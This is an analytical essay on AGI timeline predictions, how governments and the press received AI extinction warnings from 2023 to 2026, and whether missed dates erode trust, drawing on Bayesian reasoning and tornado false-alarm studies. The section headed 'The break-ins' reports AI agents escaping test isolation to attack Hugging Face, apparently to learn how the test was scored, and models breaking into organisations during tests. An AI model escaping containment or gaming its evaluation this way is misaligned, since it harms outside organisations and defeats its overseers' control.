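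A clearer definition of AGI would help, but it would not settle whether AGI has arrived. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll of 103 AI researchers that Cybernews, a technology news site, ran online between 1 and 9 October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks unlike those in its training. The respondents disagreed even though they had the same definition and the same systems to judge: 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, while 3.9% thought it impossible. The sample is too small to show much about the whole field.

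## 2023 to 2026: how governments and the press received the dates

Before 2023, mainly researchers, philosophers and enthusiasts argued about AGI. The argument reached the White House press room in March 2023, and in September 2026 one researcher's warning about AI drew more than 110 million views on X. Only some of the warnings in between included a date, but critics sometimes responded to undated ones as though they did.

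### The pause letter

OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that month, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter in which researchers and public figures asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories would not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and Gary Marcus.

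"Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter published in March 2023, called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. It did not predict when AGI would arrive, and referred only to nonhuman minds that "might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It did say when to act, responding "That point is now" to OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems.

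The institute answered its critics on 31 March in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It told people who thought the letter fed the hype about AI that it assumed AGI was possible and would come "sooner than many expected", but that it might be wrong. This forecast is so loose that even 2045 would fit it, since the researchers surveyed in 2022 had forecast human-level machines for 2060. Still, the institute needed some such assumption, because an immediate pause is much easier to justify if AGI is ten years away than if it is sixty.

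Reporters had raised the letter at the White House the day before. Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre pointed to AI principles the administration had published in October 2022 and said a "comprehensive process" was under way, according to the White House transcript (*Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre*, 2023). Peter Doocy of Fox News then told her that an expert expected "literally everyone on Earth" to die without an indefinite pause, and asked if she agreed that this did not sound good. Jean-Pierre and others in the room laughed. Doocy said it sounded crazy and asked whether it was. She mentioned the comprehensive process again.

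The expert was Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Doocy had changed the condition in his claim. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* quotes the original, which says that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current circumstances is that everyone dies. Doocy's version left out the superhuman AI, so it sounded like a prediction about the chatbots people were already using. Neither version gives a date that could have been missed. The people laughing in the room were probably reacting to how extreme the claim was and to Doocy's delivery, which Jean-Pierre called "quite something".

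### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories.

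The sentence contains no date or probability. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, reflected this accurately in *The New York Times* by writing that AI "might one day" threaten humanity. The *Los Angeles Times*, in *Prominent AI leaders warn of 'risk of extinction' from new technology* (2023), wrote instead that "proclamations of impending doom" from AI were not new, although none of the signatories had said that doom was impending. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, had said it was "not too early" to prepare, and compared the discussion he wanted with the one nuclear scientists had before anyone built an atomic bomb.

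Critics mostly attacked the signatories' motives. The Los Angeles Times quoted its own columnist Brian Merchant, who had written in March that "apocalyptic doomsaying" suited the marketing strategy of someone in Sam Altman's position. The reasoning was that a product that might end the world must be very powerful, and customers and investors like powerful products. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz noted that the centre's funding was opaque and wondered whether the campaign was connected with AI executives' calls for regulation. Facebook had earlier asked for regulation and was then consulted when politicians wrote the laws.

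These suspicions are reasonable for Altman, but they fit other signatories badly. Hinton had just left Google to speak freely, and the list included professors who study pandemics and climate change and had no AI products to sell. Meta's leaders did not sign, although Meta was also selling itself as an AI company and would have had the same commercial reason to sign. A company can profit from saying something true, so even a complete account of the motives would not show whether the claim is correct.

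TechTarget reported that other critics wanted society to deal with bias in existing AI systems before worrying about extinction. The Future of Life Institute had already answered a similar complaint about its letter by saying that people could work on both. In principle they can, but legislators have limited time, so the complaint has some force even if the extinction risk is real and the AGI forecasts were accurate.

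### GPT-5 and the White House

After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, prominent officials said for the first time that events had refuted the forecasts. The journalist Garrison Lovely describes the release in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the opening of his article for *MIT Technology Review*. Altman had said the model felt like "a PhD-level expert" in every topic, and many people expected a big step towards AGI. GPT-5 set records on standard tests, but the launch had technical bugs, OpenAI suddenly cut off access to its older models before reversing the decision, and many users felt GPT-5 was a step backwards in daily use.

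Two days after the release, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". "Doomer" is a mostly unfriendly word for someone who thinks AI may destroy humanity. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) treated the post as a statement about competition, which most of it is. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces the post in full.

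Sacks wrote that doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading AI model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he said, five American companies had models of about the same quality, which kept overtaking each other and were developing different strengths. He added that the models still couldn't set their own objectives, and that people had to prompt them heavily and check their output.

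His post contains no date, and the forecast he attacked is about what happens once AI can do most of the work of improving AI, which it could not do in August 2025. Even the scenario *AI 2027* placed that stage two years later. Until then, one would expect close competition whether or not a take-off is coming. Close competition might not prevent one company from getting far ahead, either. If self-improvement made research ten times faster and one company started three months before its rivals, it would have made two and a half years of progress at the old rate by the time they started.

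Sacks had stronger evidence against the view that a single company would already be dominant, though he conceded that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change". The economist Tyler Cowen, who posted the text on Marginal Revolution, was pleased with GPT-5 but thought it was evidence against the most extreme destructive and utopian scenarios.

The pause letter had called the same competition an "out-of-control race". Sacks found it reassuring to have five competitors because he was mainly afraid of one company or government holding all the power. The letter warned that nobody could control the machines, and competition makes it harder for any company to stop. The disagreement was over which danger to fear more, so even an accurate forecast would not settle it.

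Lovely quotes Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, as calling the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". But the best-known dates had not yet passed. Musk's was the end of 2025, Dario Amodei had said "as early as 2026", and Daniel Kokotajlo's median was no earlier than 2028.

A disappointing model can make an early date less likely without disproving it. Suppose someone gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and thought a disappointing GPT-5 was twice as likely if AGI was coming later than that. The disappointment would then lower the chance to about 11%. That is a large drop, but few people would ignore an 11% chance if the stakes were high. The bugs and the missing older models should hardly change the estimate, because they show only that OpenAI managed the launch badly.

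Marcus drew a more careful conclusion in *The New York Times*, writing that the chances of AGI by 2027 now seemed remote. He estimated that AGI was roughly eight to fifteen years away. Krishnan and Marcus were both answering people who expected AGI very soon, but a government that accepted Marcus's estimate would still have reason to prepare for AGI in the 2030s.

### The warners answer

A few months later Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or campaign for AI safety and asked whether recent events had changed their minds. Most said their timelines had lengthened slightly over the past year. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. They were no less worried about AGI itself. Kokotajlo called the posts by Sacks and Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest" and thought AI policy was getting worse.

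Several interviewees told Lovely that their case had never depended on imminence. Russell said that it "isn't about imminence". That is true of the claim that superintelligence would be dangerous, which he had defended with the example of an asteroid fifty years away, but less so of what people warning of the danger had asked governments to do. The Future of Life Institute consulted Russell, among other experts, when it wrote the pause letter, and it defended the pause partly by assuming that AGI would come sooner than many expected. Politicians who remembered that letter could fairly think that imminence had been part of the case for acting immediately.

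Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, pointed out that people used to expect AGI to take many decades, while most estimates now ranged from a few years to 20 years. A small shift back towards later dates hardly matters by comparison. She thought many people should be working on the problem if AGI were possible within even 30 years, a standard that makes even the forecast of a sceptic like Marcus urgent.

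Some critics attributed dates to warnings that gave none. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, describes both *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as asserting that superintelligent AI will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within the next decade. The description roughly fits *AI 2027*, but Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly decline to name a year. If 2035 passes without superintelligence, a reader who relies on El Louadi's description will think their book was wrong, even though the claim in its title applies only if someone builds superintelligence.

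People other than opponents also complained about the moving dates. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* appeared on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and has put a lot of money into AI safety. The post notes that the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from 2030 to 2033 within a year, and compares this with Musk's repeated postponements. It accepts that adjusting a date is not wrong in itself and that nobody can say exactly when reasonable adjustments become a repeated mistake, but argues that each postponement should prompt people to rethink the subject from the beginning. This seems good advice, though it ought to apply equally to the years in which the forecasts moved closer.

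### Whom did the warnings help?

In March 2026, Marcus argued that the people who had predicted imminent AGI had undermined their own aim of slowing AI down. By saying that language models would soon change the world, they had given the companies free publicity. In his account, the companies grew rich on a promise of AGI that they had not kept, and the White House came to believe that language models were vital to the nation's survival and began to use unreliable technology in war.

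Marcus's main example was a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Amodei had refused to let the military use Anthropic's AI for mass surveillance or for autonomous drones with no human in control. By Marcus's account, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, reacted angrily and got Altman to sign a weaker contract. Marcus suspects that Hegseth was so aggressive partly because of the hype, which the doomers had added to. He also quotes the writer Casey Mock, who complains that the doomers treated politicians as people who respond sensibly to careful arguments. They spent years on the risk that AI would disobey its makers, and apparently gave little thought to how this particular government would use AI that does what it is told.

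This criticism applies to dated forecasts in particular, because a warning about AGI in 2080 would not have made a defence secretary want today's chatbots. But Marcus cannot separate the doomers' influence from that of the companies. Axios cites a *New York Times* report that Altman, the head of OpenAI, told Trump shortly before his inauguration in January 2025 that the industry would deliver AGI during his term. If so, Trump did not need OpenAI's critics to tell him that AGI was near. Marcus says only that the hype was "perhaps in part" responsible.

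The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes a broader version of the charge, that enthusiasts and people who warn of extinction both support a picture of AI as supremely capable. This charge would also apply to warnings without dates. OpenAI's 2015 founding announcement, which the institute quotes, said it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society and equally hard to imagine how much it could damage society. People who believe the warning about damage have some reason to be impressed by the company.

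Sacks thought the warnings had harmed the industry. In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported his theory that a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex", funded by billionaires connected with effective altruism, had caused the public's distrust of AI. By January 2026 he was warning that pessimism could cost America the AI race, according to Fortune (2026). Marcus, by contrast, blamed doomers for making AI companies too powerful. Both could be partly right, since the same warning may attract generals and investors while frightening everyone else. But the public also had reasons for distrust that didn't depend on effective altruism, including fears about jobs and privacy.

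### Older apocalypses

Palladium explains the warnings by looking at when people start to believe in technological apocalypses. The Industrial Revolution produced no popular fear of this kind. Nineteenth-century intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took little notice. The first such fear to spread widely came after the First World War, when writers across the West began to predict that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. Palladium concludes that people want to believe in apocalypses far more often than apocalypses happen.

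The example from the 1930s is more favourable to those who gave warnings than that conclusion suggests. T. A. Rickard's *Man and Metals* (1932), which Palladium quotes at length, described a trend towards greater destruction and left open whether people would stop it. It did not name the weapon that would end civilisation or the year it would happen. Rickard was right about the trend. Thirteen years later, the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, though civilisation survived.

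The fear also had practical effects. Palladium credits the movement with helping to create the League of Nations and a treaty that limited the building of warships. If people heed a warning and prevent what it describes, the warning can look like a false alarm. Nobody can show that this happened between the wars, when the League failed to prevent another world war, but the possibility makes a count of predicted apocalypses that never happened less informative.

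A list of predicted extinctions, like a list of expired AGI dates, can contain only failures, because nobody would survive an extinction to record it. Palladium's history is more useful as evidence about audiences. It suggests that people become receptive to these fears after technology has visibly disrupted their lives, however strong or weak the argument is. If that is right, a sudden rise in fear of AI is weak evidence about whether the fear is justified.

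### A sceptic who changed his mind

In 2015 Dylan Matthews attended a conference of effective altruists as a journalist and was surprised that most people wanted to talk about AI. He argued in *Vox* that speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting the movement from poverty and animal welfare. In 2026 he wrote in *The AI people have been right a lot* that it is "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong.

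He identifies two bad rules of thumb he had relied on. The first was that if AI were going to matter so much, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be responding. They turned out to be worse at prediction than he thought, or less interested in it. The second was to distrust anything that sounded like futurism. He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but an AI able to outsmart a person required too many leaps of imagination.

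Recent forecasts from the same community have strengthened Matthews's trust in it. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and the forecaster Peter Wildeford made predictions about AI in 2025, which he considers very accurate except that they greatly underestimated revenues. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026. Matthews puts the likely figure at $650–700 billion.

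This is evidence that the people Matthews met in 2015 were right to expect rapid progress. It is weaker evidence that they are right about extinction, which none of those forecasts tested. Matthews says he was wrong to dismiss the possibility that AI would be hugely important, and that the people he now trusts disagree among themselves about the dangers. He still doubts that AI will soon be running robot factories in the desert. He works for the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which has funded a lot of AI safety research, though he discloses this and had criticised the cause before he worked there.

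Hanania accepts the same record of progress but remains unpersuaded because he is still waiting to see its effects on growth and jobs. This is the best form of the view that AI still looks like a normal technology, because it doesn't depend on denying what the systems can do. Neither he nor Matthews, who was persuaded by developments in AI laboratories, was mainly judging whether predicted AGI dates had been accurate.

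### The break-ins

In the summer of 2026, AI systems attacked real organisations without being told to. In the largest case, in July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of about 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves). The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to exchange tens of thousands of messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models. METR, a group that measures the abilities of AI systems, investigated the case and thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

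*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a change of feeling in someone who had read about AI risk for years, including work by Yudkowsky, Soares and their circle. In 2022, the writer found Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect disaster "intellectually convincing" but not very real. Until the Hugging Face attack, the writer still doubted, deep down, that extinction or a serious loss of control was plausible within the next few years.

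This person was reacting to an attack that had little to do with whether AGI would come in 2028 or 2038. The attack made one step in the general argument easier to believe, that a system might pursue a goal by means its makers never intended. It is much weaker evidence for the later steps, because the agents were trying to get information about a test, and people discovered and stopped the attack, as those who expect many chances to intervene would have predicted. One forum post also can't show how many people changed their minds, and its writer was already halfway persuaded.

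### Coxon and Hubinger

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, he accused the leading AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, which was one of the most specifically dated warnings to reach a mass audience. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

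Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic among millions of people who had just discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of extinction. The article lists estimates that were already old, including Hinton's of 10–20%, Musk's of up to 20% and Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". These figures measure different things, since Amodei's covers more than extinction and only Hubinger's has a time limit.

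Axios explains that a 10% estimate can express enormous uncertainty inside a laboratory. People outside compare it with the risks they accept in ordinary life. Axios imagines Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. The passengers would be alarmed whatever year he had in mind. The comparison helps to explain the shock, although an estimate for aircraft would rest on much better evidence.

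Prospect finds it odd that a junior researcher's resignation had so much effect when Bostrom, Stephen Hawking and others had said similar things for years. It suggests the posts may have been the final straw for people already uneasy about how fast AI was changing their lives. The summer's break-ins probably added to that unease. People also tend to believe a warning more readily when the speaker loses something by giving it. Coxon was an insider leaving his job, and NDTV, an Indian broadcaster, reported that he left before his equity vested.

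Hubinger was still an Anthropic employee, and Axios reports that many people saw his post as either a terrible blunder or calculated fear marketing. Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. The post would have been odd marketing, because an investor might like to hear that a company's product is immensely powerful, but not that the company has no plan for controlling it.

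In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, was calling senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers" the following week. Such a ban rests on a conditional forecast, since it would apply whenever anyone became able to build superintelligence. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board that same week, also gave a warning without a date. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects us to "permanently lose control of it", and that most people could then die.

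The laboratories' leaders had also changed their position. In 2023 no executive from the major AI companies had backed the pause letter. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating the speed of progress, and Altman said that he agreed. Moving more slowly would cost their companies revenue, but rules agreed among the leading companies could also protect them from smaller rivals. Before the essay appeared, Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, had already accused Amodei of wanting "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation, and neither argument relied on a date for AGI.

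### Standing, and the charge of crying wolf

According to Prospect, journalists believed the warnings because of who gave them. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, answered, "Wow. Oh my god." Prospect calls the lack of scrutiny dismaying. The linguist Emily Bender complains that journalists treat people in the industry as the experts, whether they are enthusiastic or afraid, and put everyone else in a "sceptics box". Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, fears that rules written for "a future fantasy" would not limit the power the companies already have.

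Prospect is right that building AI systems does not qualify someone to estimate the probability of human extinction. Hinton's forecast about radiologists shows that he can be wrong even about the uses of his own technology. But a lack of qualifications only removes a reason to believe the warnings, and gives no reason to think they are false. A journalist who took Prospect's advice would still have to examine how superintelligence might come about and what it might do.

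In October, Jones (2026) accused tech leaders of crying wolf in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for Pull the Plug, a British group that campaigns against AI's harms. He lists Bill Gates's 2004 promise to eradicate spam within two years, Mark Zuckerberg's metaverse, Musk's prediction of a man on Mars within ten years, and years of warnings about lost jobs and loss of control. He says that none of it has come to pass.

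Most of the clear failures on Jones's list are promises from people with something to sell. They are a good reason to doubt executives' optimism, but Coxon and Hubinger were predicting a disaster, and Hubinger's ten years don't end until 2036. The warnings about control had also partly come true three months earlier, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Jones has a stronger point when he complains that Coxon gave little detail about how AI would kill everyone, and that there is no evidence of the self-improvement Hubinger's scenario depends on. The second complaint goes too far, because Anthropic's model was already writing much of the company's code, though that is still a long way from a machine that redesigns itself without help.

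Jones calls the existential threat "very real" and worries about AI systems that build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. He and Marcus object to exaggerated warnings because they expect such warnings to make people ignore a real danger. Marcus fears a "boy-who-cried wolf situation when true AGI does arrive", and Jones says this is already happening and that the public "do not know what to believe".

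## Do missed dates cost warnings public trust?

Jones may be right that failed predictions have confused the public about AI, but it is reasonable to trust a forecaster somewhat less after a failed prediction. How much less depends on how confident the forecaster was.

### The price of a miss

Suppose Anna gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by a certain date, and Ben gives it 1%. A listener doesn't know which of them understands AI better, so she starts with even odds. The date then passes without AGI. Anna gave that outcome an 80% chance and Ben gave it 99%. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, the listener should multiply the odds in Anna's favour by 0.80/0.99, or about 0.8. Her confidence that Anna understands AI better falls from 50% to 45%.

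If Anna had said 90%, the factor would be 0.10/0.99, or about 0.1, and the listener should nearly stop relying on her.

| Chance that Anna gave | Factor after a miss | Confidence in Anna, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.96 | 49% |
| 20% | 0.81 | 45% |
| 50% | 0.51 | 34% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 9% |

Repeated misses gradually weaken a forecaster's credibility. If Anna gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving each year for five years, Ben gives it 1%, and it doesn't arrive, the odds favoring Anna's forecasts over Ben's fall to about 0.34 times their starting value. But if five people each give a 20% chance for the same date, a critic who counts five failed predictions is counting one event five times.

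A success would matter much more than a miss. If AGI arrived by Anna's date, the odds in her favour would rise by a factor of 0.20/0.01, or 20. About fourteen misses would cancel that out.

Scott Alexander gave AGI by 2027 a 25% chance, which is close to Anna's forecast, so he should lose little credibility if 2027 ends without AGI. Musk's forecast for the end of 2025 is harder to judge fairly because he gave no probability, so listeners have to guess how sure he was.

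A missed date can also reduce trust in the rest of a warning, since a forecaster who was 90% sure of a wrong date may be just as overconfident about what superintelligence would do. There is much less reason to suspect this of a forecaster who gave the same date a 20% chance.

### From "could" to "will"

Forecasters often say that AGI "could" arrive by some year, and their listeners may hear a stronger claim. Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, ran four experiments in which people saw how much a product varied and wrote natural sentences about it using "can" or "will". If laptop batteries lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, people wrote that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but *can* last 3.5, the most extreme value, which few of the batteries would reach.

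A fifth experiment tested how people understand "will" and "can." People sometimes took "will" to mean that something was certain, but more often to mean that it was only probable. They took "can" to mean possible, but they also thought that what can happen probably would. The two words therefore differed less in meaning for listeners than for speakers.

Suppose a forecaster who sees a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2027 says that it "could arrive by 2027", and a listener takes this to mean about 60%. When the date passes without AGI, the listener multiplies the odds favouring the forecaster over a sceptic who gave a 1% chance by 0.40/0.99, or about 0.4. The correct factor is 0.90/0.99, or about 0.9, so the misunderstanding makes the listener lose much more trust in the forecaster than the missed date justifies.

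Sceptics can have the same problem with "unlikely". Juanchich et al. note that people typically use the word for chances of 10–40%, but in experiments they also used it for outcomes that had no chance of happening because they were beyond the possible maximum. A sceptic who calls AGI by 2030 unlikely might mean that it is impossible or that it has a 30% chance.

These experiments involved familiar products whose range of performance people could see. Nobody can look up the range of possible dates for AGI, so listeners have even less information to correct their first impression. But they may discount what an AI executive says "could" happen because they suspect he is selling something.

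### Do earlier dates worry people more?

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether emphasising an early date helps people who want governments to act on AI, though they studied forecasts of unemployment, not extinction. Their abstract, reproduced in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025), describes an experiment with 2,440 American adults. Three randomly chosen groups each read a forecast that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no forecast.

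UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the experiment took place in March 2024, so the earliest date was less than three years away. Each text said experts expected machine learning and robotics to be able to replace people in many occupations, from software engineers to nurses. Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own and other people's jobs, and said how worried they were and which policies they supported.

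Earlier dates generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs. They also did not increase support for retraining, limits on automation or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). Menon and Zhang found that the three groups that read a forecast, taken together, were somewhat more concerned about unemployment than the control group but supported much the same policies.

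According to the university's account, earlier dates made people slightly more anxious, but only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss. Both can be true if the increases in the other two groups were too small to distinguish from chance. But then the results don't show that 2060 worried people more than 2026, since one group's increase can be statistically significant and another's not, even when the two differ very little.

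According to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*, worry about losing jobs within the next decade rose in the 2060 group. That is odd, because a forecast for 2060 gives little reason to expect job losses by 2034. Menon and Zhang suspect that people found the distant date more believable. If so, an early date can make a warning somewhat less credible before anyone knows whether it was right.

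The researchers did not test this explanation directly, since they did not vary how trustworthy the forecasters seemed. They also could not study missed dates, because none of the dates had passed and they questioned each person only once. The 2026 forecast expires at the end of this year, so someone could now ask the same people whether it has changed their opinion of AI experts, though most of them have probably forgotten reading it.

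### What the public expects

The Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to AI, asked Americans in its AIMS survey when they expected advanced AI to arrive. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1,099 adults answered the supplement containing the AGI questions between May and July 2023. The median respondent expected AGI in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five.

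The researchers deliberately left "AGI" and "human-level AI" undefined. Experts usually treat the two as nearly the same, so many respondents who said AGI would come first probably had something weaker in mind. Still, the median American's predicted date for AGI passed in the summer of 2025. If missed dates destroy trust, people should also have become more suspicious of their own predictions.

In the same survey, 48% said they were concerned that "AI is likely to cause human extinction", and 49% thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 2.5% who thought it was too slow. Most supported a six-month pause (69%) and a ban on AI that is smarter than humans (63%). People's opinions were probably less settled than these figures suggest. For example, 71% supported regulation to slow AI down, but 37% opposed it when the researchers asked about opposition instead. The two add up to 108%, so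 the wording must have changed some answers.

For *When Will AI Transform Society*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 adults in Sweden to take a survey between June and October 2024, and 1,026 did. Only 28.4% thought AI would ever lead to machines that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, and about one in eight expected this within ten years. Only 5.4% chose "more than 20 years", although the abstract says that people placed the development that far away. Among those who expected it at all, the median answer was 11 to 15 years.

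More Swedes (33.9%) expected superintelligent machines beyond human control than expected machines that could do every job. The two answers can be consistent, since a machine could be smarter than any human and still be unable to do physical work such as repairing a roof. But respondents may also not have thought much about how the questions fitted together.

Part of the contrast between the countries comes from differences in the survey questions. Americans could give "AGI" any meaning, but Swedes were asked about machines doing every job, which AI researchers also expect much later than HLMI. Neither country's answers support the twenty-year claim. The typical American expected AGI almost immediately, and most Swedes did not expect machines ever to match people at every job.

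### Has concern fallen?

The available polls don't show that concern about AI fell after GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, or after Musk's deadline at the end of that year. It might have fallen if missed dates were making people stop listening. TechRadar's *New study finds most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast* reports a YouGov poll for *The Economist* in which 71% of Americans said that AI was developing too quickly. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 51% said it was moving faster than they had expected, and these people may remember their own underestimate better than the missed dates.

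The three polls make a collapse in concern since 2023 look unlikely, but they used different questions, so comparing them can't reliably show whether concern has risen or stayed about the same. The 71% is well above the 49% in the AIMS survey, but close to the 72% of Americans who preferred to slow AI down in another organisation's 2023 poll, which the Sentience Institute also cites.

People can worry about a technology without trusting those who make it or warn about it. According to TechRadar, 76% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll thought businesses were not open enough about how they use AI, and 74% wanted the government to do more to regulate it. The AIMS respondents had trusted government less than AI companies and engineers, yet most also wanted regulation. These answers are about businesses and government, so they don't show whether people believe scientists who warn of extinction.

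None of these surveys measured the effect of a missed AGI date on trust. That would require comparing people who noticed the miss with similar people who didn't, and asking both groups how they would respond to the next warning. National polls can't separate the effect of missed dates from that of other changes, such as better AI systems and fears about jobs, so growing alarm about the technology could hide a loss of trust.

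### Tornadoes that never came

Researchers have more evidence about false alarms in weather warnings. About three quarters of the US National Weather Service's tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that nobody confirms a tornado at the place and time given. Forecasters have long worried about a false-alarm effect, in which people respond less to warnings because earlier ones were false.

Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes this happening in Carnation, an American town whose emergency alarm kept going off by mistake. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and waited, but nobody came. Becker, a resident, said that if the alarm sounded again she would still feel a rush of panic but would wait to find out whether it was real. She still believed in the danger but no longer trusted the alarm enough to leave at once.

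Larger studies disagree about how common this is. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. They measured each area's false-alarm ratio, the share of its warnings that turned out to be false. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between areas) raised expected deaths by 12–29% and expected injuries by 14–32%, other things equal. They did not observe how people responded to warnings, so they had to infer that people in places with more false alarms took less care.

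Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned 804 people in places that had had a tornado or a tornado warning, usually within a few weeks of the event. The survey covered 17 events between 2008 and 2010. People in counties with higher false-alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. The published coefficient implies that a ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking action.

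These people did not seem to know how many false alarms they had experienced. Almost two thirds rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although the official ratio was above 50% in most of the counties. After Trainor and colleagues allowed for other factors, the official ratio did not predict people's impressions, and those impressions did not predict what people did. False alarms may affect people without their keeping count, or the counties may differ in some other way that the researchers did not measure. The findings also call for caution because only 11% of the people the researchers tried to reach took part.

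*Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in four online surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. A county's actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people took action, and people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to protect themselves. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take more precautions. The average ratio in these counties was almost 90%, so a few more false alarms may have made little difference.

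According to the review by Trainor and colleagues, most earlier studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes also found no false-alarm effect. The effect probably exists in some circumstances, but it is much less dependable than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests.

People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% described a reasonable warning of an event that didn't happen, but 35% described a warning given without good reason. A few thought forecasters had lied. Someone who trusts AI researchers might likewise put a missed date down to bad luck, while someone who already thinks they are advertising will see it as proof of that. The study also found that people who trusted their local weather forecasters reported fewer false alarms, though it is unclear which caused the other.

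### How far the comparison goes

Tornado warnings differ from AGI forecasts in ways that could make missed AGI dates either more or less damaging to public trust. Everyone knows tornadoes exist, and about a quarter of the warnings come true, which helps people keep trusting the rest. Nobody has seen a superintelligence cause a catastrophe, so there are no correct warnings to restore confidence after a missed date.

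People hear tornado warnings several times a year from one official source and learn within about an hour whether they were right. Predicted AGI dates come from hundreds of people who use different definitions, and take years to expire. By then, most listeners will have forgotten who said what, so they could fail to notice a wrong prediction, or blame everyone who warns about AI for the one forecast they remember.

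Acting on an AI warning is also harder than acting on a tornado warning. A family can shelter in its basement for half an hour with little trouble, but regulating AI takes years of political work and could delay useful products. A small loss of trust may therefore matter more for AI warnings. We can't learn from tornado studies which of these differences is most important.

### Snow forecasts in the laboratory

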